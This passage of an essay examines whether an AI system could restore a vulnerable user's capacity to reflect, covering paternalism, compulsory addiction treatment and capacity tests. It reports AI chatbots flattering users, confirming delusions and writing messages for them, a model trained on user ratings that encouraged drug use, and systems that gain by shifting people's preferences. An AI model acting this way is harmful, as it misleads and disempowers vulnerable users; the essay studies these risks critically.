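|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

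These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development. The rates were higher still among vulnerable users, so Mara's conversations would belong to the riskiest group.

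When the AI distorted users' beliefs, it usually agreed too readily with what they already thought and seldom invented things. In some conversations it told users that ordinary technical faults proved someone was persecuting them. In others it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, and a few later regretted sending them because the words weren't really their own.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. This fits the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which training on simulated users' ratings taught a model to encourage users who were tempted by drugs to take them. A developer who trained Mara's system on her approval would risk the same result. The potential for disempowerment also seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and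 a change in who gave feedback could explain it.

These findings are worrying, but they concern outcomes rather than capacities, as the researchers point out. Someone who lets the AI write a public comment that misstates their view counts as disempowered, even if they could easily have written a better one. The researchers also saw only single conversations, not what people did afterwards. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether regular users become worse at working out what they want.

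### Delusions linked to chatbots

In the most serious reports, people lose touch with reality while talking to a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens when already vulnerable people use a chatbot intensively and it flatters them or gives them false information.

Drugs can be involved when a chatbot reinforces delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A system that agreed with whatever Mara believed while intoxicated could also undermine what her clinician had told her.

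Other patients had no such history. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer who had her first psychotic episode with no previous psychiatric illness or substance misuse, although she had been under stress from several sources.

It is hard to say what helps people recover, because the evidence consists of individual cases. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks of antipsychotic medication he had improved only a little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her delusions went away in hospital with antipsychotic medication.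 They returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted a prescribed stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily.

Medication probably helped her, and stopping long chatbot sessions seems sensible for people in her position. But she had also stopped one drug and restarted another before her relapse, so we can't tell how much the chatbot contributed. The young man's increasing use may likewise have caused his poor progress, or it may have been a symptom of his illness. For now, a clinician who treats someone like Mara should at least ask how much time she spends using AI systems and what responses she gets.

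### Tests of how assistants treat users

Developers can also test an assistant before it talks to anyone vulnerable. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives, such as leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Language models write messages from imaginary users and grade the assistant's replies.

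Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely. Anthropic's models did best on the six behaviours together but worst on avoiding value manipulation. That behaviour matters more for Mara than most of the others, so a developer who picked an assistant by its overall score could pick the wrong one for her. These results date from September 2025, and the ranking may have changed because developers have released several newer models since.

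A good score also shows only that an assistant behaves well towards imaginary users. An assistant might get full marks for asking Mara what matters to her without making her any more able to answer.

### What a trial of restoration would have to measure

A trial of capacity restoration needs an outcome that improves when people think better and doesn't improve just because they have moved towards one side. One possible outcome is how well they judge arguments. Suppose participants are deciding whether to stay on a long-term prescription. After their conversations with the AI system, an independent researcher shows them arguments for stopping and for continuing. Half the arguments on each side are sound, and half contain a mistake, such as a misleading statistic. Participants rate the strength of each argument from 0 to 10.

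The researcher can then calculate two numbers. The first, how far a person leans towards stopping, is their average rating of arguments for stopping minus their average rating of arguments for continuing. The second, their discernment, is their average rating of sound arguments minus their average rating of flawed ones. The figures below are invented.

| | Sound, for stopping | Flawed, for stopping | Sound, for continuing | Flawed, for continuing | Lean towards stopping | Discernment |
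|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| After successful persuasion | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After successful restoration | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Persuasion moves a person toward one side without changing their discernment, while restoration improves their discernment whichever side they end up favoring. The researcher should calculate discernment separately for arguments on each side, because people may become very good at spotting mistakes only in arguments they dislike.

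The trial should also check for steering. The system could present the case for stopping first to a random half of the participants, and the case for continuing first to the rest. If the two halves reach different decisions on average, the order is influencing them. In the first conspiracy experiment to test both directions, people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it differed by nearly 26 points. A system that restores reflection should produce a gap close to zero.

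Several other outcomes would be worth measuring:

- **Decision-making capacity.** A clinician who doesn't know which group a person was in carries out the MacArthur interview, with no AI system present.
- **A new decision.** Participants work through a choice they never discussed with the system, such as whether to move in with a friend.
- **Response to new facts.** A month later, participants learn one fact that should affect their decision and one that shouldn't. They ought to reconsider only because of the first.
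- **Reliance on the system.** Researchers record how often participants consult it about decisions they used to make alone.
- **Duration.** Researchers repeat the main tests after at least six months, when much of the effect of ordinary persuasion would have faded.

The proportion of participants who stop taking the drug should not be a measure of success, for the same reason that it was a poor one in trials of motivational interviewing. Nor should satisfaction, given how much people like misleading conversations. A study could record formal measures of control, such as empowerment, alongside other measures, but a person can score well on them without questioning a craving.

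The comparison groups matter as much as the outcomes. One group could read a fact sheet with the same information the system gives, and another could talk to a trained person for the same length of time. If the fact sheet worked equally well, the system would have done nothing for people's reflection beyond informing them. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

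Mara should not be among the first participants. Researchers could start with people who can clearly consent and who face a less dangerous choice, such as whether to change careers. If the system passed, they could move on to people recovering from addiction or an abusive relationship. Clinicians would watch for overdoses, severe distress and signs of delusion, and could end the trial early.

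## Whether restoring capacity is paternalistic

Unlike volunteers in a trial of capacity restoration, Mara did not agree to it beforehand, so an AI system that attempts it for her own good looks paternalistic. How paternalistic the attempt is depends partly on how she responds.

### What counts as paternalism

In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described paternalism as interference with a person's liberty of action for that person's own good. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition with three conditions:

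1. Someone limits a person's liberty or interferes with their decision-making.
2. They do so against the person's will, without consent, or without regard for what the person values or prefers.
3. They do so for the person's own good.

This definition covers manipulation as well as force. A doctor who hides a bad prognosis to spare a patient's feelings acts paternalistically without using force. Mara's partner interfered with her far more, but not for her good, so his interference was abuse rather than paternalism.

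The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not adequately voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides voluntary ones. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If he doesn't know the danger and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by who pulls him back is a soft paternalist at most. If he knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, pulling him back is hard paternalism. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that preventing people from harming themselves through choices that are less than substantially voluntary is always a good reason for a criminal law, but that preventing harm they voluntarily risk to themselves never is.

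Defenders of restoration can argue that it leaves the outcome to the person. A clinic that tries to get Mara off opioids has chosen an outcome for her, whereas the AI system aims to let her judge for herself and will help her continue if she decides to.

This argument shows only that restoration avoids paternalism about whether Mara takes opioids. The steps that lead up to her decision can still be paternalistic if she doesn't want them, because being able to think for oneself is also a good that one person can impose on another. A father who makes his daughter attend a philosophy class is still making her go, even if he doesn't care what conclusions she reaches.

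### Mara accepts, refuses in withdrawal, or refuses calmly

Suppose first that Mara agrees to everything the system suggests. If her agreement is real, there is no paternalism, because nobody is acting against her will. But she may be agreeing out of habit, or because the system left something out, for example by recommending one clinic without mentioning that others offer the same prescription with fewer visits. The system should tell her which steps are optional and ask about them separately, since agreeing to see a clinician on Monday doesn't mean agreeing to talk about her partner on Thursday.

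Now suppose her supply has run out, and on the second night she is sweating and vomiting. She tells the system to cancel the next morning's appointment with a clinician because she can't bear to wait. She can't think beyond the next hour, so her choice is hardly voluntary, and soft paternalism permits some interference. The obvious step is to get a clinician to relieve the withdrawal that night with methadone or buprenorphine. She is asking for an opioid, so she may accept this treatment, which would leave the system very little to override. If she refuses that too, the system could keep the appointment, make sure she has naloxone and ask her again in the morning.

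Some philosophers would object even to this. *The Duty Against Paternalism* argues that liberals should protect freedom rather than autonomy. Only rational creatures can be autonomous, but children and animals can be free. A confused person's choice therefore also deserves protection, and others should intervene only with that person's consent. On this view, the system wrongs Mara by keeping an appointment she told it to cancel.

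That seems too strict for a delay of one night, which hardly burdens her if she meant what she said and could save her life if she didn't. But the objection gets stronger as the interference grows, since a month in a locked ward would be a heavy burden whether or not she meant it.

Finally, suppose Mara is stable and has a secure prescription. She can explain what her partner did and what her options are, and she calmly says that she wants no more conversations about it. Continuing against her wishes would be hard paternalism, so the system has to stop, even if she has never met anyone who gave up opioids.

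The system shouldn't assume that anyone who refuses has failed to understand fully. Levy (2012), in *Forced to be free?*, distinguishes three things that "fully informed" might mean. A patient might have received the information in a form she can grasp, she might have grasped it, or it might also have changed her attitudes as it should. By the third meaning, Mara would count as uninformed until she changed her mind, and the system could describe any amount of hard paternalism as soft. The system should require only that she has grasped the information.

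If she never completes the interviews the threshold requires, the system may treat her decision as unsettled, but her prescription continues as before.

### Caplan's argument for forcing treatment on addicted people

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan would allow much more than a night's delay. Caplan (2008), in *Denying autonomy in order to create it*, defends forcing treatment on people with severe addictions for a limited time. His argument is roughly this:

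1. Doctors should respect a refusal of treatment because they should respect the patient's autonomy.
2. People with severe addictions have lost much of their autonomy, because they can't control their drug use.
3. Temporary treatment can give them back that control. Caplan has in mind naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids.
4. Forcing such treatment on them can therefore create the autonomy it seems to deny.

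Critics mostly dispute the claim about lost control. Foddy and Savulescu, who regard craving as a strong appetite, would reject it outright. Susanne Uusitalo and Yvette van der Eijk argued in 2016 that the neuroscience doesn't show that addiction determines what people do. On their view, people who use drugs keep some control over their actions, and forced treatment meant to "restore" control is hard to justify.

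*Addiction, Competence and Coercion* (2014) accepts that addicted people lose some capacity but says that the usual tests miss the loss. The tests measure how well a patient thinks during a single clinic visit, whereas addiction appears as repeated failures to control consumption over months. The paper compares an addicted person to a son who walks barefoot over broken glass towards a cliff, reaching for fruit that overhangs the path. He says he no longer really values the fruit, and when he reflects he may agree that he is heading for a fall, but he keeps walking.

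The paper defends coercion only when an addiction is extremely severe and threatens great harm. It concedes that by the time the harm is serious enough to justify forcing someone into treatment, it is often too late for the treatment to do the good it might have done.

Caplan's argument works best for someone like the son, who can't act on what he values. But Mara says she values the drug. If the dosing changed her values and left her self-control intact, more self-control would only make her better at getting opioids.

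Naltrexone would also be a strange way to restore her judgement, because it blocks the effects of opioids while it is working and so settles the question she is supposed to decide. If she took it while still dependent, it would cause severe withdrawal. A steady prescription relieves her desperation and leaves her free to choose either way.

### Evidence on compulsory treatment, and the new laws

Even if Caplan is right about lost control, his argument holds only if forced treatment restores it. In 2016 Dan Werb and colleagues reviewed the research on compulsory drug treatment and found only nine studies that met their criteria. Three found no significant difference from a comparison group. Two found that compulsory inpatient treatment reduced drug use or reoffending, two found that compulsory treatment made reoffending worse, and two had unclear results and no comparison group. In 2023 Anees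 Bahji and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and concluded that there was no high-quality evidence for or against involuntary treatment.

The studies varied widely, since compulsory treatment can mean anything from a detention camp to weekly group meetings. They mostly measured drug use and crime rather than the ability to decide, so the claim that matters most to Caplan remains largely untested.

Compulsory treatment also puts people who use opioids at risk of returning to their old dose after a break. Anders Ledberg and Therese Reitan found in Swedish records that people were especially likely to die in the first two weeks after leaving compulsory care.

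Victoria's Severe Substance Dependence Treatment Act 2010, an Australian law, comes close to treating restored capacity as the purpose of detention. Detention is meant to give the person medically assisted withdrawal, time to regain the capacity to decide, and a chance to enter treatment voluntarily. The authorities can detain someone for at most 14 days, and only if the person is unable to make decisions about their substance use, detention is urgently necessary to save their life or prevent serious damage to their health, and no less restrictive option is available.

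According to *Addiction, Competence and Coercion*, doctors working under the Act reported that around 40% of the people they treated had stayed abstinent. They thought longer detention would work better. The paper concludes that involuntary treatment is better than none, but the figure doesn't show this, because some of these people might have stopped anyway and nobody compared them with a similar group who were free to refuse.

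Recent laws and policies allow or encourage more involuntary treatment. Alberta's Compassionate Intervention Act, passed in May 2025, lets relatives, health professionals and police apply for an order to treat someone whose addiction is likely to cause serious harm. A panel can order up to three months in a secure facility. In California, a wider definition of "gravely disabled", in effect in every county by January 2026, allows involuntary treatment of people who can't meet basic needs, such as food or personal safety, solely because of a severe substance use disorder. A US executive order of July 2025 encouraged wider use of civil commitment (court-ordered detention for treatment) and told federal officials to end support for Housing First.

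These measures depend mainly on danger and need rather than on whether a person can decide. The Albertan arrangement would also worry anyone in Mara's position, because if relatives can apply for an order, a controlling partner may be able to use one as a threat. A panel should therefore always find out what an applicant stands to gain.

Brendon Saloner argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2026 that mandated drug treatment can expand freedom if it meets three criteria, including that the treatment is likely to benefit the person. Addiction medicine clinicians replied in *Rethinking Mandated Drug Treatment* (2026) that places that criminalise drug use and offer little support are unlikely to meet these criteria. They point to the lack of evidence that mandates work better than voluntary care. They also expect mandates to bring people charged with minor offences under court supervision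 and to make unstable lives more unstable. They think voluntary treatment near people's homes, with strong social support, would expand freedom more.

Their argument is persuasive as a guide to spending, because someone who can't get a flat or a methadone prescription has never had the chance to accept help. It doesn't fully answer Saloner, since a few people in serious danger would refuse even excellent voluntary care. But a government can't tell who those people are until it has offered the care. Mara might refuse a clinic because it is an hour away by bus, so the system should look for better offers before anyone considers an order.

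A formal order is also a poor measure of how much pressure someone feels. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* cites research in which about 35% of people sent to treatment by a court did not feel coerced, while a similar share of those who referred themselves did. Some of those who referred themselves may have been under pressure from a partner or an employer.

### Levy's argument that constraints can increase autonomy

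Levy makes a milder proposal than Caplan, and it applies to patients in general. He argues as follows:

1. Doctors seek informed consent in order to protect autonomy, which he understands as people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values.
2. People reason badly in predictable ways, especially when they are ill, tired or frightened.
3. These errors reduce autonomy. They lead people to misjudge what will serve their values, or to act on impulses they don't endorse.
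4. Some constraints on how patients choose would reduce the errors without imposing anyone else's values.
5. Such constraints can therefore increase autonomy.

Levy cites an experiment in which people listened to a message about smoking and cancer through heavy static, which they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it less often than non-smokers when the message warned of the link, and more often when it disputed the link. Mara might similarly pay less attention to what she would rather not know. Levy also cites a study of people who had become disabled. By about eight weeks they reported mostly positive emotions, although able-bodied people expect to stay miserable in that situation. If Mara is sure she could never enjoy life without opioids, she may be making the same kind of mistake.

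Later studies have weakened other evidence in the paper. Levy cites a study in which correcting a false news story made some readers believe it more, but Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on dozens of topics with thousands of people and almost never found this. He also relies on the idea that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource. When 23 laboratories jointly tested a version of that idea in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. The argument still stands because people make many predictable mistakes, but plain information may help patients more than he suggests.

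The constraints he proposes always leave the final decision to the patient. They include consent specialists who know the common errors and tell patients when they suspect one. A specialist might tell a patient that she will regret her choice. Patients might have to meet people who chose each option, or wait through a cooling-off period. Clinics could even slow down the withdrawal of consent, for instance by requiring several counselling sessions, especially if the patient had agreed to this in advance.

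In *Comment on Levy's ‘Forced to be free?’*, the philosopher Jan Narveson doubts that this is really paternalism and objects to how Levy describes the liberal view that Levy opposes. Levy takes liberals to reject paternalism because individuals usually know best how to pursue their own good. Narveson replies that their objection is moral, because an outsider, however well informed, has no authority to override what a person prefers for herself. If so, no number of experiments on bad reasoning would give a consent specialist the right to interfere with Mara's choice.

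Levy can accept most of this, because his specialists can argue with patients but not overrule them. But Narveson's objection counts against making it slow to withdraw consent. A patient who has to attend four counselling sessions before she can leave a treatment has lost some control over her body in the meantime, even if the final decision is formally hers.

In *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics*, Keeling argues that Levy, in a later essay, fails to establish a related claim, that nudges which make people more receptive to evidence respect their autonomy. This matters for an AI system, which could easily choose the hour, tone and order of topics that make Mara most receptive, and so manage her without her knowledge. The system could avoid much of this by telling her why it prefers to talk in the morning and letting her choose another time.

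Levy's argument is also hard to apply to Mara. He wants to help patients pursue their own conception of a good life, which counsellors can usually roughly identify. Where they can't, he relies on goods that almost anyone would want, such as health and the absence of suffering. These goods aren't enough to determine whether Mara should choose gradual withdrawal or a lifelong prescription. A specialist who told her that she would regret her choice would be guessing at her values. The AI system's procedure already introduces her to people who made different choices, and it should leave out the confrontation.

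### Whether making people reflect is itself paternalistic

Most people decide most things without much thought and are content to do so. The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman defends this in *Burning Down the House*, which a critical review from the Mises Institute quotes at length. Responding to a suggestion that the state should encourage people to reflect more on their choices instead of restricting drugs, he argues that reflection takes time people would rather spend on projects they care about. "With respect to a great many decisions," he writes, "we do not want to engage in greater reflection." He calls forcing people to deliberate about everything "its own form of officious paternalism", and worse than blocking a single option, because it dictates where they direct their attention.

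Koppelman also holds that liberal rights presuppose people who can choose what ends to pursue. Liberalism therefore requires that people develop their moral and rational powers "to some minimum degree", which is why adults may treat children paternalistically. The reviewer finds it odd that he would stop people from taking dangerous drugs because they choose badly, yet leave them free to let the state choose for them.

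Still, his two claims fit together reasonably well for Mara. Her helpers may try to give her some minimum ability to question her desires, but they shouldn't make her spend her time using it. If she can think about her opioid use but would rather think about her garden, she is living much as other people do.

Requiring people to choose can also be paternalistic, as Sunstein (2014) argues in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*. Some people prefer not to choose because they are busy, fear making a mistake or find the question painful. An institution that insists on a choice because choosing is good for them overrides that preference. Sunstein thinks this may still be the right policy where it doesn't lead to more or worse mistakes and where people need to learn and develop preferences of their own. That describes Mara fairly well after years in which her partner decided for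 her.

Sunstein recommends asking people whether they want to choose or would rather accept a default. The system could ask Mara whether she wants to decide about opioids this month or continue her prescription for now. Sunstein admits that some people would rather not be asked even this. The default also isn't neutral, because it continues the opioid use that her partner started. But it keeps her safe, she can change it whenever she likes, and any other default would require her to act before she was ready.

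An offer can be valuable even if Mara never accepts it. Walker (2020) argues that choice sometimes matters because it expresses a patient's equal standing as a competent member of society. In those cases, the opportunity to choose is what matters. Mara's partner denied her that standing every time he tampered with her food, whereas the system respects it by asking her what she wants and accepting "not now" as an answer.

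Her reluctance to reflect may be another result of what he did, for example if he mocked her whenever she questioned anything. That possibility is a good reason to raise the subject again in a few months, perhaps with someone else present, and to ask whether talking about it frightens her. But it doesn't justify insisting, because by that reasoning no manipulated person's refusal would ever count.

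### Why later gratitude can't justify the treatment alone

Someone who forces treatment on Mara may expect her to thank them later, because many psychiatric patients who regain capacity approve of what their doctors decided. But the treatment might have produced the approval.

People's judgements of what has happened to them are fairly easy to shift. In an experiment that Levy describes, doctors left the instrument in place for a while at the end of some patients' colonoscopies, which was uncomfortable but less so than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than patients who had the shorter version did, and they tended to be more willing to return. A clinic could improve its ratings in the same way by making the last days of a forced stay pleasant. People also come to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Another study found this even in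 people with amnesia, who may not have remembered what they chose. So if Mara eventually agrees to stay in treatment, agreeing may itself raise her opinion of it.

Suppose one clinic forces people off opioids and another forces people onto a lifelong prescription. A year later, 80% of the patients at each clinic say they are glad it happened. If gratitude were enough to justify force, either clinic could seize Mara, even though the two would push her in opposite directions.

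Researchers ask patients whether they are glad that someone intervened, but seldom ask people who were left alone whether they are glad no one did. If 80% of the people left alone also said yes, the treated patients' gratitude would be very weak evidence about whether to intervene.

It is still worth asking whether a patient is grateful afterward. Her gratitude counts for more if she knows what the alternatives were, no longer depends on the people who treated her, and can say what they did badly. Lasting resentment from someone who has recovered is a strong sign that something went wrong. But whoever decides tonight can only predict how Mara will feel next year, so they need a justification that would hold even if she never thanked them.

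### How far safeguards help

Advance consent is the best safeguard, because the helper then carries out a decision the person made. On a calm day, Mara could tell the system to wait 24 hours before cancelling any medical appointment, however much she insists. A delay on a bad night would then be her own decision. But she can't have agreed to anything before the first week, when her agreement is most needed. If her helpers say she would have agreed if asked years ago, they are guessing at the values nobody can recover.

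A rule requiring the least restrictive measure keeps interference small, but even gentle interference with a calm refusal is hard paternalism. Under this rule, relieving Mara's withdrawal is better than detaining her, and asking her again is better than either. Restrictions aren't always easy to rank, though. An AI system that gently raised the subject every day for a year might intrude on her more than a single unwelcome appointment would.

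A time limit guards against well-meant extensions, like the longer detention the Victorian doctors wanted, but only if someone sets it before anyone knows how Mara is doing. Even then, it can't excuse an intervention that should never have started.

Independent review helps most with the middle case, where someone has to judge whether a refusal was voluntary. A clinician who has spent weeks trying to help Mara may come to see every "no" as a symptom. A reviewer with no stake in the result might not, but reviewers can share the assumption that nobody in their right mind wants opioids. One way to test for this assumption is to give reviewers her records with her preferred option blacked out and ask whether she is able to decide. If they change their answer once they learn which option she prefers, they were judging her choice rather than her capacity.

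Together, these safeguards can justify a short delay while Mara is in withdrawal, whether or not she is grateful for it later. They answer Koppelman's objection only if she can also decline to reflect. A calm, informed refusal is still voluntary with the safeguards in place, so if she gives one, the system should tell her how to reopen the subject and then stop raising it.

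## Whether the baseline problem returns

When an AI system accepts Mara's calm, informed refusal, it relies on somebody's view of how calm and how informed a refusal has to be. That person has a good deal of power over her, which suggests an objection to the whole strategy:

1. To restore someone's capacity to reflect, a helper needs a standard for when they have regained it.
2. Every such standard favours some values over others.
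3. The standard therefore does the work that the person's lost values were meant to do.

If the argument succeeds, restoration only moves the baseline problem. Mara's helpers no longer have to guess what she valued before the dosing, but they judge her present answer by values that may not be hers either.

The first premise is hard to deny, because without a standard nobody could tell when to stop the restoration. An invented example shows how much the choice of standard might affect the outcome. Suppose 100 people are in Mara's position, and 60 want to continue taking opioids while 40 want to stop. Suppose also that 90% of those who want to stop meet the standard, but only 45% of those who want to continue do. The system then accepts 36 decisions to stop and 27 to continue, although most people wanted to continue. It keeps working with the 33 who wanted to continue but didn't meet the standard,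 and some of them may change their minds before they meet it.

Testing the system on matched pairs of simulated patients would show whether it applies its standard unevenly. It wouldn't reveal a bias in the standard itself, because whoever creates the pairs must first decide what counts as reasoning equally well.

### Can a capacity test be neutral about values?

Cressida Auckland, a legal scholar, describes the law's approach to capacity as a cliff edge. The state defers to people who have the capacity to make a decision and may decide for people who don't. Lawyers generally assume that the test for capacity must be neutral about the values behind a decision, because otherwise the state could overrule anyone whose values it disliked. An English court held in 1997 that competent patients may refuse even life-saving treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all".

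Holroyd (2012), in *Clarifying Capacity*, argues that the Mental Capacity Act's requirement that a patient understand already involves values. To see why a doctor is offering treatment, a patient has to recognise that she is ill. On the account of illness that Holroyd adopts, being ill means falling undesirably short of some standard of good functioning. Mara would have to accept the fact that she craves opioids and also that the craving is a departure from good health, which is partly a value judgement.

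Holroyd doesn't conclude that patients must share their doctors' idea of health. Nearly everyone agrees that a heart attack is bad, but people disagree about whether erratic sleep is a health problem, and someone who thinks it is may not mind. An assessor can instead ask whether a patient's view of her condition fits the norms of health she accepts. Mara might say she sees dependence as something like diabetes, which people manage with daily medicine, and an assessor could accept that.

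This protects people with unusual values, but it becomes circular in Mara's case. Holroyd adds that the norms that matter are those a patient would accept if she reflected under optimal conditions, because her present state may distort her judgement. To apply the test, an assessor would need to know what Mara would think after reflecting well, but the assessor is testing her because nobody knows yet whether she can reflect well.

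In *Hidden Substance*, Freyenhagen and O'Shea (2013) argue that neutral accounts of autonomy fail more generally. They call an account neutral if it uses only values and norms that the person being assessed accepts. A severely depressed woman might understand every fact about a treatment and consistently refuse it because no future seems worth having. Under a neutral account she would probably count as competent, which they regard as a mistake.

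Defenders of neutrality could exclude everyone with a mental disorder, but Freyenhagen and O'Shea point out that psychiatrists use outside norms to diagnose disorders. One diagnostic manual lists "undue preoccupation with productivity" as a sign of a personality disorder, and people with that disorder typically don't consider their preoccupation undue. Defenders could instead test whether a person is consistent, acts in character, is free of compulsion, or would not feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on it, but Freyenhagen and O'Shea reject these tests too.

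The test of alienation is especially important here because it comes from Christman's account of autonomy and is part of the standard suggested for Mara. If the dosing changed how she judges her desires as well as the desires themselves, she may feel no alienation and easily pass the test.

Freyenhagen and O'Shea acknowledge that they rely mainly on intuition when they say that such disorders undermine autonomy. A strict defender of neutrality could reply that the depressed woman is competent and that doctors should respect her refusal. That reply is consistent, but most people would find it hard to accept, especially if treatment would probably restore her interest in living within weeks.

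Other critics reach similar conclusions. Charland complained that the usual capacity tests concentrate on reasoning and neglect the emotions and values that people need to weigh anything. Harcarik and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to add emotions and values without overruling people whose values are merely unpopular. In *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, Hass (2022) argues that assessors can't rationally exclude judgements about a patient's values, and that trying to do so sometimes harms patients. Hass would prefer a test whose values are explicit.

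An assessor's values can also affect how much evidence of capacity they demand. Holroyd discusses the view that assessors should be surer of a person's capacity when the decision is risky, because wrongly respecting such a decision could be fatal. Both of Mara's options carry serious risks, including a fatal overdose if she stops and later relapses. An assessor who notices only the dangers of continuing will demand more evidence of her capacity if she chooses to continue.

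The second premise therefore seems to be true, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. A standard can favour knowledge, patience and independence without favouring abstinence, though it will still have some influence on what people choose. For example, someone who values spontaneity may be impatient with a rule that she must consider the same question twice, a week apart. But the objection works only if the standard replaces Mara's own values, and standards differ greatly in how far they do this. If she only has to say what opioids do to her health, she can still choose either option, but if she has to give her health "proper weight", the assessor has nearly made the decision for her.

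### The patient who chose to be manic

A standard for who may decide can leave the decision open, as a real case shows. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Doctors were treating him with deep brain stimulation, which sends a current through electrodes implanted in the brain. After three years the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help.

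When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. No setting left him both clear-headed and able to move. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him then. He chose the ward and was legally committed to it, as he wished.

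Such cases are unusual. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that 4% of patients with electrodes in this part of the brain develop hypomania, a milder form of mania.

The doctors' standard was not neutral, because it gave the man authority to decide when his judgement was clear, not when he had energy and grand plans. But it left the choice to him, and he chose to give up his clear judgement. If the doctors had wanted to maximise his capacity, they would have kept him in the nursing home. They only needed him to have enough capacity for one decision, which is also all that Mara's threshold requires.

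The case was easier than it might have been, since he may well have wanted the same thing while manic. If he had chosen the nursing home while clear-headed but begged to stay as he was while manic, the doctors' standard would have determined which choice prevailed. He also couldn't leave his bed when he was clear-headed, which may have put pressure on his choice, much as withdrawal would on Mara's.

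The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient might have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated from his life when not. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it doesn't rest on anything he said. If Kraemer is right, the patient was competent when the stimulation was off but felt like himself when it was on.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, argue that a change in someone's values and self-understanding is not bad in itself. Almost everyone goes through such changes, for example after a divorce or the death of a partner. They think what matters is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. That is a sensible test, but a manic patient may feel liberated because he is manic,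 and Elsa may feel liberated because the cult taught her to.

### When someone is competent in both states

Sometimes a person is able to decide in each of two states but chooses differently in each. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease, a brain stimulator and bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She fully understands both options in both states.

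Meier and D'Sa suggest that clinicians offer patients like Ruth the chance to decide in both states, and list five ways to proceed if the answers differ. The table applies these five options to Mara, whose answers might differ before and after a dose.

| Which answer counts | What this would mean for Mara |
|---|---|
| The one from her usual state | Her partner's dosing is the reason she is usually on opioids |
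| The latest one | Whoever decides when to stop asking can influence the result |
| The earliest one | It would probably be her least informed answer |
| The one she gives after reading her reasons from both states | She has to read them in one state or the other |
| One she would give in both states | Her helpers look for an option she accepts before and after a dose |

They don't recommend one strategy for every case, since the choice depends partly on what makes a preference authentic. Even if Ruth reads the reasons she gave with the stimulator on and with it off, she has no neutral point of view from which to compare them, because she is always in one of those two states.

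Mara's position is worse than Ruth's because no switch returns her to life without opioids. If she stopped for a day, she would be in withdrawal, which is not how she was before her partner began. Meier and D'Sa note that some effects of a drug on the brain may outlast the drug. Both of Mara's answers therefore come from someone dependent on opioids.

The last strategy in the table suits her early decisions. If she agrees, both before and after a dose, to a prescription she can change later, her helpers don't have to choose between two versions of her. The strategy may not work for the decision about the next ten years, because before every dose she might want to continue, and after every dose she might want to stop. Meier and D'Sa also warn that if clinicians keep redesigning the options until the answers match, the patient may have little left to choose between.

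### Eight ways to score a person whose wants change

Carroll and colleagues have modeled this problem mathematically. In their model, a person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each possible state has its own reward function. The AI system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world.

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his natural self never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while his influenced self always wants to see it. A developer therefore has to choose whose scores the system should use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system.

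| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system may gain by changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in the wishes the person began with |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path |
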